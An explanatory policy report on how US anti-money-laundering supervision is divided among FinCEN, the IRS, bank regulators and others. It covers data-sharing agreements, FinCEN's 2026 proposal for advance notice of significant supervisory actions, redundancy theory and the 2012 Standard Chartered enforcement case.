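The IRS was the least satisfied. Its officials said they got very little from their agreement with FinCEN and had to collect figures that FinCEN did not appear to use. They asked to renegotiate, but FinCEN declined because the agreement was only three years old. The two agencies also disagreed about whether FinCEN had held the meeting the agreement required. In a 2008 FinCEN survey, however, 64 percent of the federal and state agencies with such agreements found FinCEN's information sharing valuable for making regulation more consistent and improving compliance.

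### The agreements that came later

FinCEN signed its first information-sharing agreement with a state, New York, in April 2005, and soon had agreements with more than half of the state banking agencies, according to FinCEN's *Financial Crimes Enforcement Network Signs Information Sharing Agreements with State Banking Agencies*. It signed an agreement with the SEC in December 2006, and by October 2008 it had agreements with 46 state agencies.

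The CFTC approached FinCEN in the fall of 2004 but did not sign an agreement with it until January 15, 2009. The two agencies took more than four years to agree on terms like those that five bank regulators had already accepted. GAO reported that both sides had caused delays.

The CFTC did not compile statistics on BSA examinations of futures firms or on the violations examiners found. The futures self-regulators had not given FinCEN their examination procedures. FinCEN therefore could not tell whether futures firms faced the same standard as banks and brokers, and neither agency could easily identify the industry's common weaknesses.

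Secrecy rules did not cause this delay. FinCEN already had the right to demand periodic reports from any agency examining on its behalf, and the CFTC did not need a new law to sign the agreement in 2009. By the fall of 2008, as the agreement neared, the CFTC had drawn up reporting templates and was receiving reports from its self-regulators, which suggests that it could have started earlier.

### Why examiners need BSA reports

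An examiner who can search a firm's suspicious activity reports (SARs) before a visit can use them to decide where to look. Suppose FINRA is about to examine two brokers of similar size with similar customers. If one filed 60 SARs last year and the other filed none, the examiner would probably spend more time on the second broker's monitoring. The examiner could also compare each broker's own list of filings with what FinCEN received.

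In 2009 the examiners with the best access were not always the ones who did the most examinations:

| Supervisor | Access in early 2009 | Later developments |
|---|---|---|
| IRS | Full; it stored the reports | |
| Bank regulators | Direct, but only to reports about depository institutions; limits on downloads | OCC lost a separate bulk copy in 2022 |
| SEC | Direct | |
| CFTC | Agreement signed in January 2009 | |
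| FINRA | None; had to ask the SEC or FinCEN | Agreement close to completion in September 2013 |
| National Futures Association | None | Applied for access in December 2020 |
| States | Some had direct access | FinCEN expected agreements with 80 percent of state agencies that examine for BSA compliance |

FINRA does most of the BSA examinations of brokers, but its officials told GAO that requesting every SAR for every firm would have overwhelmed the SEC. They asked FinCEN for SARs mainly when they suspected that a firm had not filed all those it claimed to have, and they often had to wait for a reply. FINRA therefore used SARs more to confirm suspicions than to plan examinations.

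SEC staff read 100 to 150 SARs a day from securities and futures firms, while the CFTC, which regulates the futures firms, still had to ask FinCEN for reports case by case.

In 2009, bank regulators could search the reports that banks filed, but not those filed by money services businesses. The car-wash owner sent cash to his bank through a money transmitter. Even if the transmitter had filed a suspicious activity report naming him, the national bank's examiner could not have looked it up.

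GAO concluded that without direct access to reports, some supervisors were less able to send examiners where the risk was greatest. That inference is reasonable, but GAO did not measure how many violations examiners missed as a result. The IRS had full access and still examined firms rarely, so access to reports does not make up for a shortage of examiners.

### Who can see the reports now

After the 2009 audit, FinCEN signed eight new access agreements with state regulators and expanded twelve others, according to GAO's follow-up. In fall 2012 it introduced a new search system, FinCEN Query. In September 2013 FinCEN was completing an agreement with FINRA, eleven years after FINRA began working on one.

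The process took longer in the futures industry, where FinCEN dropped the idea of giving the National Futures Association direct access because the CFTC advised against it. In 2019, GAO recommended that FinCEN explore the idea. FinCEN disagreed but told the CFTC's staff what an application would need to contain, and the association applied in December 2020. GAO then closed its recommendation as implemented, without recording whether FinCEN had granted access.

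Thousands of officials can now search the database, and more recent criticism concerns how well FinCEN controls their access. The Treasury inspector general's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026) reports that FinCEN had given direct access to about 450 outside agencies and 14,000 users, though its figures mostly date from 2019. Another 11 agencies received copies of entire BSA datasets to load into their own systems, where about 35,000 users could access them. Most of these users may not be examiners, since law enforcement and intelligence agencies use the same data.

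The auditors found that FinCEN had no record of why it began offering bulk copies or how it had reviewed each agency's request. Its policy required it to reconsider each agency's need at least every five years, but it had not done so. One FinCEN list showed 13 agencies with bulk access and another showed 14, while the auditors counted 11.

For more than ten years, the OCC had bulk access to SAR data without a written agreement on how it should protect the data or whom it could share them with. FinCEN disabled the access in 2022. OCC officials told GAO in 2009 that they had been receiving a monthly disc of SAR data for about five years, so the bulk access may have begun with those discs. The OCC found the data valuable for catching misconduct by bank insiders and judging operational risk.

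FINRA spent years seeking an agreement that would let it search the reports, while the OCC received copies of many of them without any agreement. FinCEN closely scrutinized the request from FINRA, a private body, but did little to check on the OCC, a government agency that already had the data.

Many of the agreements that FinCEN did sign were also out of date. In 2019 it still relied on 32 signed before 2001. Unlike newer agreements, these did not let FinCEN inspect how an agency handled the data or require the agency to report when it revoked a user's access. Treasury OIG acknowledged that separate security rules, updated in 2018, covered both points, but warned that agencies might not know about the newer requirements.

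FinCEN accepted all 14 of the auditors' recommendations. By February 2026 it said it had renewed more than 70 percent of its access agreements and was rewriting its procedures, but the auditors had not verified these claims.

### Whether the reports led to cases

In a survey of six federal law enforcement agencies described in GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), more than 72 percent of personnel said they had used BSA reports in investigations. But FinCEN cannot tell from this use alone which reports helped or what happened to the cases.

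Firms want to know which suspicious activity reports (SARs) investigators found useful, because SARs take a lot of work and are hard to improve without that feedback. Supervisors would benefit from it too. An examiner can check that a bank filed its SARs on time and filled in every field, but needs evidence from investigators to judge whether the bank is reporting the right things.

GAO found in 2019 that feedback on BSA reports was irregular. One law enforcement agency published annual figures on reports that led to investigations and indictments. FinCEN released such figures only occasionally, often in speeches. It began giving individual institutions feedback on their reports in 2017, but reached relatively few of them.

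The data are missing partly because they are hard to collect. An investigator might find a suspect's address in a SAR, build the case from wiretaps and bank records, and see a conviction three years later. Someone would then have to decide whether the SAR contributed and record the answer in a system that also tracked the conviction. Agencies could still record when they used a report, but many did not. A study that FinCEN completed in 2020 found that agencies collected data on the value of BSA reports inconsistently or not at all.

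Congress tried to fix this in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which requires the Justice Department to give the Treasury annual statistics on the use of BSA reports, including how often they contributed to arrests and convictions. GAO reported in 2022 that none of the agencies Justice had contacted, including its own components, had supplied those statistics. Justice's first annual report instead contained qualitative information and figures that FinCEN already had.

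GAO has nonetheless closed all four of its 2019 recommendations as implemented. Two concerned the futures industry, and the other two asked FinCEN to review how to publish data on the usefulness of reports and how to give individual firms feedback. GAO closed the data recommendation because FinCEN had completed its study and Congress had made the Justice Department responsible for the statistics, though these still did not exist. It closed the feedback recommendation because FinCEN had reviewed its options and planned a new liaison office. FinCEN had done roughly what GAO asked.

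### Results scattered across agencies

GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found that the government could not reliably total the results of all its money-laundering investigations. Doing so would not in principle require tracing individual reports, but the Justice and Homeland Security Departments and other agencies each tracked their own convictions and forfeitures. Some Justice data covered several agencies, but nobody had complete figures for the whole government.

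FinCEN's surveys of law enforcement agencies were a poor substitute. Response rates were between 2 and 10 percent from 2018 through 2022, and FinCEN had not checked whether respondents differed from those who didn't reply. The respondents may have been mostly the heaviest users of the reports.

GAO made three recommendations, all of which remain open:

- **Progress on the 2020 act.** GAO asked FinCEN to publish regular, complete updates on the 31 sections of the act that it has to implement. FinCEN revised its website and said in January 2026 that it had assessed its progress, but it had no formal plan for regular updates.
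- **Surveys.** GAO asked FinCEN to make its surveys more reliable. FinCEN redesigned them for 2025 and asked its contractor to test whether the people who did not respond were skewing the results.
- **Results of investigations.** GAO asked Justice to lead work on a method for producing government-wide figures. Justice gave the job to the Organized Crime Drug Enforcement Task Forces, a program that already combined data from several agencies.

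The task forces had begun matching their data fields with those of partner agencies and hoped to build a single government-wide database. They reported progress in February 2025, though a shortage of resources was slowing them. The Justice Department ended their operations in July 2025 and formally abolished the program that September. It divided some of their functions and resources among the FBI, its own management division and the Department of Homeland Security. GAO has not reported which of them, if any, took over the database.

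### What secrecy law prevents

The law does restrict these exchanges, but it explains fewer of the failures than the agencies' caution might suggest.

SARs are confidential because a leak could warn a suspect or expose the employee who filed the report to retaliation. FinCEN told GAO in 2009 that self-regulators raised special problems because they were private bodies, and the CFTC worried about leaks. These concerns are good reasons for strict conditions, but they do not show that the law forbade access. FINRA was already obtaining individual SARs on request, and FinCEN's public notice about its BSA records, last updated in 2014, lists self-regulators among the bodies that may receive them. The two federal regulators overseeing self-regulators were subject to the same law, but the SEC supported direct access for FINRA while the CFTC opposed it for the National Futures Association.

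Bank examination reports are confidential as well. Secrecy lets a bank discuss its weaknesses frankly with its supervisor and prevents a critical report from starting a run on deposits. Under the 2004 agreement, each regulator still owns what it sends to FinCEN. FinCEN may use the material in its investigations. It may also rely on facts from the material in an enforcement order after notifying the regulator, but it needs written approval for any other public use.

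State law adds an obstacle. If a state and a federal regulator jointly hold information about a bank, the 2004 agreement lets the federal regulator pass it to FinCEN only with the state's approval. This requirement made the exchange slower and more complicated, but the agencies found a way to meet it through the 2005 letter agreement, which gave states a standard procedure for handling such information.

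The barrier inside the IRS is harder to remove. Tax law makes tax returns, and most of what the IRS learns from them, confidential even from IRS employees unless they need the information for tax work or an exception applies. According to TIGTA, the IRS keeps its list of firms with BSA duties in a separate database, named "Title 31" after the part of the federal code that contains the BSA. An IRS auditor who notices check-cashing fees on a liquor store's tax return generally cannot just tell a BSA examiner to visit. Information moves more freely in the other direction, as the tax leads from BSA reviews show.

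The cash reports that car dealers and other ordinary businesses file can fall on either side of this barrier. IRS examiners usually check them under tax law, but they use the BSA if the business must also have an anti-money-laundering program, as many jewelers must.

The IRS also has information problems that tax secrecy does not explain, such as slow referrals to FinCEN and inconsistent records. Its database showed 24,212 closed BSA reviews for fiscal years 2014 through 2016, but its performance reports showed 23,043, and the IRS could not account for the difference. Better records would fix that discrepancy, but only Congress can let BSA examiners search tax returns for unregistered businesses. This would weaken confidentiality for everyone who files a return, and some business owners might respond by reporting less of their income.

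## Would FinCEN's proposed role in bank supervision repair the division?

FinCEN's proposal would repair part of the division, and only for banks. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed that the federal bank regulators show it their more serious anti-money-laundering actions 30 days in advance and consider its nonbinding comments. The proposal would also make it harder to act against a bank that has designed a sound program but carries it out imperfectly. Neither change would apply to money transmitters, casinos or brokers, and the IRS would still have to refer its cases to FinCEN.

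### The second attempt at a new program rule

The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 called for compliance programs that direct more attention to higher-risk customers than to lower-risk ones. In July 2024, FinCEN proposed rules to carry this out, and the four federal bank regulators proposed matching rules the next month. Some commenters objected that the rules would add costs without improving programs. Others feared that examiners would still penalize firms for devoting less effort to low-risk customers. FinCEN withdrew that proposal and issued a new one on April 7, 2026, with comments due by June 9.

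The new version is meant to change how examiners behave as well as what firms do. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in October 2025 of a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation" in supervision. When FinCEN announced the proposal, it said the rule would promote more consistent evaluation of banks and support the Treasury's effort to reduce the compliance burden.

FinCEN's April rule was still a proposal on September 10, 2026, according to American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026), a page advertising a sponsored seminar on how to prepare for it. There is no sign that FinCEN had finalized it by December. In November, FinCEN proposed a separate rule on customer due diligence, the work of understanding customers and monitoring their accounts, according to an FDIC press release (2026). The April rule would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issues the final version,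 so it would not bind anyone until December 2027 even if FinCEN issued that version in December 2026.

### How the 30-day notice would work

The procedure begins when a regulator intends to take what the proposal calls a "significant AML/CFT supervisory action". This means a written communication or formal decision in which the regulator identifies a weakness, violation or unsafe practice under the BSA, sets out what it expects the bank to do, and calls for significant or program-wide changes. Examiners' observations, suggestions and informal comments do not count.

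The steps are as follows:

1. At least 30 days before acting, the regulator writes to FinCEN's Director. It encloses the relevant parts of the draft report or order, the examiners' working papers and the information the bank submitted, but it need not send anything the bank may claim as legally privileged.
2. FinCEN may ask for more information, and the regulator must respond as far as is reasonably practicable.
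3. FinCEN may comment on the planned action, including on whether it thinks the bank's program is effective.
4. The regulator must consider the comments, and then makes its own decision.

The regulator can give less than 30 days' notice if it needs to act sooner against an "unsafe or unsound practice or condition". It alone decides whether this exception applies, so FinCEN could not use the procedure to delay an urgent case.

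FinCEN's view would not bind the regulator. Under the proposed text, the regulator would not have to explain why it disagrees or wait beyond the 30 days for an answer, and FinCEN would not have to reply. An IRS referral is very different, because no one can impose a BSA penalty on the firm until FinCEN decides.

When FinCEN reviews a planned action, its Director would have to consider whether the bank has given law enforcement highly useful information or used innovative methods that produce results, such as monitoring accounts with artificial intelligence. The Director would also consider that a small bank with low-risk customers may have little to offer in either respect.

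The proposal differs from the 2004 agreement mainly in timing. If the OCC plans to send a bank a letter on March 1 about its untested program, the agreement lets the OCC notify FinCEN as late as March 31. Under the proposal, the OCC would have to get the draft to FinCEN by about the end of January.

| | 2004 agreement | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a serious case | Within 30 days after the regulator cites the problem | At least 30 days before the regulator acts |
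| What triggers it | A significant violation or deficiency | A planned action that calls for significant or program-wide changes |
| Examiners' working papers | On request, within 45 days | Relevant papers sent with the notice |
| Legal form | Agreement between agencies | Regulation |

### A higher bar for action against banks

The proposal separates designing a program from carrying it out. A bank "establishes" a program by putting the four required elements in place, with a compliance officer located in the United States. It "maintains" the program by implementing it "in all material respects".

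Under the proposal, once a bank has properly established its program, FinCEN could take enforcement action over the program only for a "significant or systemic failure" to implement it. The same limit would apply to significant supervisory actions by FinCEN, and by bank regulators using authority FinCEN delegated to them. The proposal would not limit action against a bank that has failed to establish a program, and it would not affect criminal liability.

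FinCEN gives examples of failures in both design and implementation. A bank's program is badly designed if the bank's own testing shows that a new type of customer is high-risk but the bank keeps treating those customers as low-risk. The limit would not protect that bank. Implementation fails when a bank has good controls but too few staff to apply them consistently, or when its monitoring software misses a material share of its transactions. FinCEN lists these among common ways of falling short in a material respect. A few late reviews in an otherwise working program would probably not count as a material failure.

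The limit covers only actions over the program requirement. Failing to file a suspicious activity report breaks a separate rule, so FinCEN could presumably still fine a bank for that. The duty to notify FinCEN is broader and covers planned actions over any BSA requirement.

The limit may have little effect on formal orders, because the bank regulators' joint statement already generally rules them out for isolated or technical faults. It would have a larger effect on less formal written demands, which make up most of regulators' responses to BSA problems and can also count as significant supervisory actions.

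### Action that regulators take under their own laws

FinCEN's proposed rule would apply to the bank regulators only when they use delegated authority, as the law firm blog Subject to Inquiry notes in *Old Wine, New Bottles* (2026). But the regulators also have their own powers under banking law, including the power to set and enforce requirements for banks' BSA compliance (Orrick, *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements*, 2026).

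An examiner who reviews a bank's BSA program during an ordinary examination uses authority under both the BSA and banking law. If the regulator issued its order under banking law alone, FinCEN's rule by itself would not require notice or set a higher bar for the order. FinCEN also cannot change the statute that requires a regulator to issue a cease-and-desist order when a bank fails to correct a previously reported problem. A bank with a well-designed program could therefore still face an order for leaving such a problem unfixed, even if FinCEN thought the problem too small to justify one.

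The regulators could close most of this gap by writing the same terms into their own rules. The OCC, the FDIC and the NCUA proposed matching changes alongside FinCEN's in April, according to Covington's *FinCEN Proposes Reform of AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join them, although it had done so in 2024 and FinCEN (2026) lists it among the agencies consulted on the new version. The Federal Reserve issued its own proposal in July.

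FinCEN assumes in its text that all four regulators will take part. The text sets out how the Director would review actions that a regulator proposes under FinCEN's rule or the regulators' own program rules, and it cites the Federal Reserve's rules along with those of the other three agencies. The distinction between establishing and implementing a program would apply to every type of firm, but FinCEN expects it to have the greatest economic effect on banks, because only banks would have matching regulations that bind their supervisors.

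How well this works depends on how closely the final rules agree. Currently, a bank that complies with its regulator's program rule automatically complies with FinCEN's. The proposal would remove that provision, on the grounds that the rules will be consistent. If the Federal Reserve's final rule differed from FinCEN's, a state-chartered bank that belongs to the Federal Reserve System would have to satisfy both. FinCEN seems aware of the problem, since it asked commenters how to make its regulations and those of the bank regulators "function harmoniously".

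Matching rules would also be easier to undo than a statute. Each regulator could later amend its own rule, and FinCEN could not stop it.

### Which of the audited faults would it fix?

The proposal most directly addresses cases that never reached FinCEN because of how examiners labeled them, such as those the Treasury's inspector general found at the OCC. The new duty would depend less on these labels. A letter about a "weakness" would trigger notice just as a letter about a "violation" would, if it called for significant or program-wide changes.

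Examiners could still sometimes avoid the procedure, even unintentionally, because they would decide whether the changes they want are significant and whether to raise a concern in writing or informally. An examiner short of time might choose an informal comment, which requires no notice, over a letter that has to wait 30 days.

The proposal may also replace one classification problem with another. Regulators that once disagreed over the line between a violation and a deficiency would have to distinguish a failure to establish a program from a failure to implement one, and decide which implementation failures are significant. Orrick notes that the regulators would have discretion over these terms and that it is unclear where they would draw the line.

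That choice could determine whether a regulator acts. Suppose a bank doubles its business with foreign customers and does not hire anyone to review the extra alerts. One regulator might say that the bank failed to update its program for a new risk, which counts as a failure to establish the program, and act at once. Another might see a good program with a temporary backlog and conclude that it could not act. The best argument for the procedure is that FinCEN would see cases from all the bank regulators, so its comments could bring their judgments closer together over time.

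But FinCEN would see only the cases in which a regulator planned to act. If the FDIC intended to order changes at one bank and the OCC intended to overlook the same fault at another, only the FDIC would have to notify FinCEN. FinCEN could advise the FDIC to be more lenient, but it might never hear of the OCC's case. The procedure is therefore better suited to restraining strict regulators than to correcting lenient ones. FinCEN would still have to find leniency through the reports it gets under the 2004 agreement, requests for particular files, or its own examinations.

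FinCEN would also have trouble judging how useful a bank's reports had been, because law enforcement agencies do not consistently record which reports they used. It might know much less about the usefulness of reports from a midsize bank, if investigators used them without telling FinCEN, than about those from a large bank that regularly helps investigators. The proposal would make this information more important without providing a new way to collect it.

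### The firms left out

FinCEN's estimates of the number of firms show how narrow the new procedure would be:

| Federal examiner | Firms | Share of firms | Must notify FinCEN before acting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank regulators | 8,623 | 2.3% | Yes |
| IRS | 354,537 | 96.1% | No |
| SEC | 4,633 | 1.3% | No |
| CFTC | 954 | 0.3% | No |
| FHFA | 13 | Less than 0.1% | No |

The IRS's total includes 307,212 agents, such as stores that send money on behalf of a transfer company. Without them, the IRS would still be responsible for about 77 percent of the firms and the bank regulators for 14 percent. Banks handle far more money than corner stores, so the number of firms understates the banks' importance. But the audits found the widest gaps in supervision among the firms the IRS is responsible for.

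Extending the notice procedure to the IRS would do little good. The procedure gives FinCEN a say before another agency acts, but the IRS can usually do no more about a serious violation than refer it to FinCEN. The audits pointed to a need for faster decisions on referrals and some penalty for small but repeated violations. The proposal provides for neither, and it would leave unchanged the regulation that reserves civil penalties for FinCEN.

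The proposal would also create a new difference between industries. FinCEN could not fine a bank with a well-designed program for a minor failure to carry it out, but a money transmitter with an equally good program would have no such protection. This difference is hard to reconcile with FinCEN's reason for keeping the power to fine, which is that penalties should be consistent across agencies. FinCEN asked commenters whether the limit should cover other firms too. Extending it would remove the difference but make it harder to penalize firms that are seldom penalized now.

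The part of the proposal that covers every industry is more modest. FinCEN would use nearly the same wording in its compliance program rules for all eleven types of firm. Currently, a bank's controls must "assure ongoing compliance", while a broker's need only be "reasonably designed to achieve compliance". A governing body or senior management would also have to approve the programs of money services businesses and casinos, which FinCEN's rules do not currently specify. IRS and OCC examiners would start from much the same text, but they would still have separate procedures and very different amounts of time for each firm.

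The 365 banks without a federal financial regulator would come under the same program rule as other banks, and the limit on FinCEN's enforcement would protect them too. The IRS would remain their federal examiner.

The proposal would not require state regulators to notify FinCEN, because they act under state law. This could complicate joint work. If the FDIC and a state examined a bank together, the FDIC might have to wait 30 days before sending its findings while the state was free to send its own. The FDIC would also need the state's approval to give FinCEN jointly held information, unless the agencies changed the 2004 agreement. The proposal makes an exception for the bank's privileged material but does not mention the state's.

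The proposal also brings investment advisers no closer to supervision under the BSA, because FinCEN left out its postponed rule for them. FinCEN is handling the rules for stablecoin issuers separately.

### Would banks save money?

Supporters can argue that banks would spend less time answering criticism of minor faults and more time looking for criminals. FinCEN expects banks to face fewer enforcement and supervisory actions over isolated mistakes. It estimates that federally regulated banks and credit unions spend $3.7 billion to $5.4 billion a year on compliance programs, so even a small improvement could be worth a lot.

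But FinCEN concludes in its economic analysis that the net change in costs would be hard to distinguish from zero, because firms would mostly move resources from low-risk to high-risk work. The benefit would come from catching more crime for the same money, and FinCEN says it lacks the data to estimate how much more. This claim is weaker than the promise of a lighter burden, but it may be more realistic.

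Banks would also have to trust examiners to accept their choices. A bank that stops reviewing thousands of low-value alerts saves money only if its examiner does not make it resume the reviews. The limit would bind examiners as well as FinCEN, so it could give banks more confidence than another guidance document would.

### Delay and weaker enforcement

The most obvious drawback of the notice procedure is delay. FinCEN concedes that the procedure would create "additional layers of review" and asked for ways to keep it from holding up examination reports. A month is short compared with the 12 to 18 months between bank examinations, and regulators can move faster in an emergency. But preparing the papers and answering FinCEN's questions would also take time, and a serious but not urgent problem at a bank could continue for a few more weeks.

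Weaker enforcement is a more serious concern. Examiners often deal with small problems before they become large ones, and a bank might take a written demand more seriously than a suggestion. If the regulator has to wait until a failure is significant or systemic, it may act too late. FinCEN replies that examiners could still comment informally, and that banks ignoring these warnings would risk formal action later. It also says it does not want "paper programs" that meet the rule's technical requirements without detecting crime.

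The IRS's experience gives some reason to doubt that warnings are enough, since many firms in TIGTA's sample repeated violations after an earlier review. Bank examiners, however, return regularly and can take stronger action if nothing changes. Still, the proposal would work best if regulators tracked informal comments and followed up on them, which the proposed rule does not require.

### Can FinCEN handle the notices?

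FinCEN would have to review actions that result from the work of many more people than it employs. It estimates that 8,000 to 10,000 federal examiners review firms for BSA compliance, while it plans to have a staff of 273 in fiscal 2026, most of whom do other work.

The number of notices FinCEN receives would depend on how regulators interpret a "significant" action. The United States has about half as many federally regulated banks and credit unions now as in 2008. If regulators acted as often per institution as they did then, they would take about 20 formal actions and nearly 1,800 informal ones a year. FinCEN could easily study 20 cases in depth. If every informal action also required notice, it would receive about seven cases each working day, with working papers attached. The true number would probably fall in between, since many informal actions concern small problems and the new limit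 would exclude some of them.

FinCEN expects the whole rule to cost it $6.2 million in the first year and about $7.5 million in an average later year, which is about 4 percent of its fiscal 2025 budget. These estimates also cover outreach, monitoring and enforcement, but not what the consultations would cost the bank regulators. They assume that FinCEN gets the extra money. Without it, FinCEN would have to cut other work.

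If FinCEN were short of staff, it would comment on only some cases, perhaps those involving the largest banks. The regulators could proceed with the others after 30 days without an answer, so those cases would go ahead much as they do now. The extra step would not make supervision any more consistent.

FinCEN asked about two ways to reduce the workload. One is to require notice only for banks with at least $10 billion in assets. This would keep the cases with the most money at stake but exclude community banks, some of which were in the inspector general's review of missed notices. The other is to let banks ask for a consultation. Banks would presumably ask when they expected FinCEN to be more lenient than their regulator, so FinCEN would get an even less balanced picture of how the regulators treat similar faults.

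## Would a single supervisor do better?

A single supervisor would probably do more for money transmitters and check cashers than for banks, because it could fine them without a referral from the IRS to FinCEN. Banks already have regulators that can examine and punish them, and other agencies can step in. Merging those regulators would make standards more consistent and responsibility clearer, but it would remove that backup. New York's 2012 action against the bank Standard Chartered shows both the value of a second authority and the trouble it can cause. The European Union and the United Kingdom are centralizing parts of their supervision, but neither reform has produced results yet.

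### Two chances to catch the same fault

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic argument for duplication in government in a 1969 article. He described a flight that landed safely despite a rudder fault because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. He argued that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system". He thought organizations needed redundancy too, and warned that one with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021).

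A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter for supervision. Suppose that a bank's compliance program has a serious fault, and that any supervisor who examines the bank has a 30 percent chance of missing it. If two supervisors examine the bank independently, the chance that both miss the fault is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. If the second simply accepts the first one's findings, the chance goes back up to 30 percent. The results for some other arrangements are as follows:

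| Arrangement | Chance that the fault goes unnoticed |
|---|---|
| One supervisor | 30% |
| Two supervisors, each responsible for different firms | 30% |
| Two for the same firm, working independently | 9% |
| Two for the same firm; the second relies on the first half the time | 19.5% |
| Two for the same firm; the second always relies on the first | 30% |
| One that examines the firm every year and one that visits one firm in 29 | 29.3% in a given year |

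The second row shows why redundancy requires overlapping jurisdiction. If a country has a dozen supervisors but each firm answers to only one, a firm's faults have only one chance of being discovered. Much of the American system is divided this way, so the number of agencies is a poor guide to how many will examine a particular firm.

The last row uses the IRS's 2005 examination rate. A money transmitter with a state license formally has two supervisors, but the IRS visits so rarely that it adds almost nothing. Doubling its visits would still leave the figure at 28.6 percent.

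Independence is also harder to achieve than it sounds, because two agencies that use the same manual, train their examiners together and read the same consultant's report are likely to overlook the same things. The bank regulators' shared manual, for instance, may have made their mistakes more alike.

A second supervisor has drawbacks even when it works independently. If each supervisor has a 10 percent chance of wrongly criticizing a sound program, the chance that at least one does so is 19 percent. The bank also has to answer two sets of questions, and the public may have to pay for two sets of examiners.

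### Would each agency do less?

The calculation assumes that an agency works equally hard whether or not another one is watching the same firm. But an agency with too many banks to examine might reasonably spend less time on one that another agency has just examined. If both agencies do this, neither may examine the bank properly.

*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) models this problem as a game. Earlier research had treated the agencies' behavior as given. In Ting's model, a political leader decides how many agencies should handle a task, and the agencies, whose goals may differ from the leader's, then choose their policies or how much effort to make. The model can therefore represent agencies that leave the work to each other and agencies that compete.

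In the example above, two independent supervisors would do better than one until each missed about 55 percent of faults, since 0.55 × 0.55 is roughly 0.3. That is nearly twice the single supervisor's miss rate, which leaves a fairly wide margin, but the margin disappears if the agencies also rely on each other's findings. An agency can also work harder if it fears the embarrassment of a rival finding what it missed.

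### Standard Chartered's two supervisors

From 2001 to 2007, Standard Chartered, a British bank with a branch in New York, hid the names of Iranian clients from that branch. American sanctions rules then allowed some dollar payments for Iranian clients to pass through New York if they began and ended at non-Iranian banks abroad. The bank in New York had to check that each payment qualified, which could delay it. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Order Pursuant to Banking Law § 39* (2012), employees in London replaced the code identifying the Iranian bank with a full stop before forwarding the payment message, so the branch's software had no Iranian name to detect.

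The state banking department and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York were already supervising the branch closely. Examiners had found weaknesses in its monitoring of suspicious activity, and in October 2004 the branch signed an agreement with both authorities to repair its BSA program. The agreement also required it to hire an independent consultant to look for suspicious transactions over more than two years.

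The order alleges that the consultant left out information at the bank's request, and quotes one of the consultant's partners calling the draft a "watered-down version". In 2006 New York regulators asked for 12 months of figures on Iranian payments. The bank found 2,626 such payments, worth more than $16 billion, in its records for 2005 and 2006, but gave the regulators only four days of data. The state and the Federal Reserve Bank lifted the agreement in 2007.

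This is the state's account, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Standard Chartered Bank Agrees to Forfeit $227 Million for Illegal Transactions* also says the bank misled both regulators by not disclosing these payments during the review.

The branch formally had the overlapping supervision recommended in redundancy theory, but both supervisors depended on what the bank and its consultant told them, so they were misled by the same omissions. An independent check would have needed the original messages in London, because the versions that reached New York no longer contained the names.

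Neither supervisor seems to have discovered the scheme. According to the state's order, the bank began an internal investigation after law enforcement authorities contacted it in early 2009. Standard Chartered (2012) said it went voluntarily to all the relevant American agencies, including New York's, in January 2010, but according to the order, it did not tell the department until May.

### New York acts alone

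By the summer of 2012 the bank was negotiating with several federal agencies. New York had created its Department of Financial Services a year earlier by merging its banking and insurance regulators. On August 6 the department's head, Benjamin Lawsky, published the order without waiting for the federal agencies. He accused the bank of hiding about 60,000 payments worth at least $250 billion, and directed it to explain why it should keep its New York license. Losing the license would have ended its dollar-payment business there.

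The bank's shares fell 16 percent the next day, which cut its market value by $17 billion. It settled on August 14. According to *Statement from Benjamin M. Lawsky, Superintendent of Financial Services* (2012), the bank agreed to pay $340 million, install a monitor for at least two years and have state examiners on site.

A news report from that week, *New York Standard Chartered allegations 'blindsided' US Treasury*, cites unnamed sources who said the state's move had angered the Treasury and the Federal Reserve and complicated the settlement talks. Some federal officials had received almost no notice. According to American Banker's *Standard Chartered Pays $340M to End Enforcement Showdown*, the department shocked both London and Washington because other banks had settled similar allegations quietly.

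The talks survived. On December 10, 2012, the bank settled with the federal agencies and the Manhattan district attorney:

| Authority | Date in 2012 | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| New York State Department of Financial Services | August 14 | $340 million |
| Justice Department and Manhattan district attorney | December 10 | $227 million |
| Federal Reserve | December 10 | $100 million |
| Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) | December 10 | $132 million, covered by the $227 million |

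The bank therefore paid $667 million in all, and just over half of it went to a single state agency.

### Who was right about Standard Chartered?

The two sides disagreed about who should have acted first and about what the bank had done wrong. The state emphasized the $250 billion in payments with missing names. Standard Chartered replied that more than 99.9 percent of its Iranian payments had complied with the sanctions rules and that the rest were worth less than $14 million.

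Federal findings partly support both. The settlement agreement with OFAC states that the bank left information out of about $250 billion in payments, but that the vast majority do not appear to have broken the Iran rules. OFAC's *Enforcement Information for December 10, 2012* (2012) lists 488 Iranian transfers, worth about $24 million, as apparent violations. Payments involving Sudan, Libya and Burma bring the total to about $133 million, which is more than the bank had admitted but only about 0.05% of the $250 billion.

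Much of the difference comes from the agencies' different jobs. OFAC enforces sanctions, so it counted the payments that sanctions prohibited. New York licensed the branch and needed honest records from it, so it also treated concealing a lawful payment as an offense. In the criminal settlement, the bank admitted to falsifying the records of New York financial institutions, according to the Manhattan District Attorney's Office's *Standard Chartered Bank Reaches $327 Million Settlement for Illegal Transactions* (2012).

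The Federal Reserve also took the deception seriously, however. It said that a significant portion of its $100 million penalty was for the information the bank had given its examiners (Federal Reserve Board, 2012). We cannot know whether it would have been as strict if New York had not gone first.

The case gives redundancy theory mixed support. Having two supervisors did not help uncover the payments, but it let New York punish the bank without federal agreement, and the bank paid about twice what it owed under the federal and county settlements alone. New York's action also led to a public quarrel and a sudden fall in the bank's share price. The fall might have been larger than the evidence of illegal payments justified.

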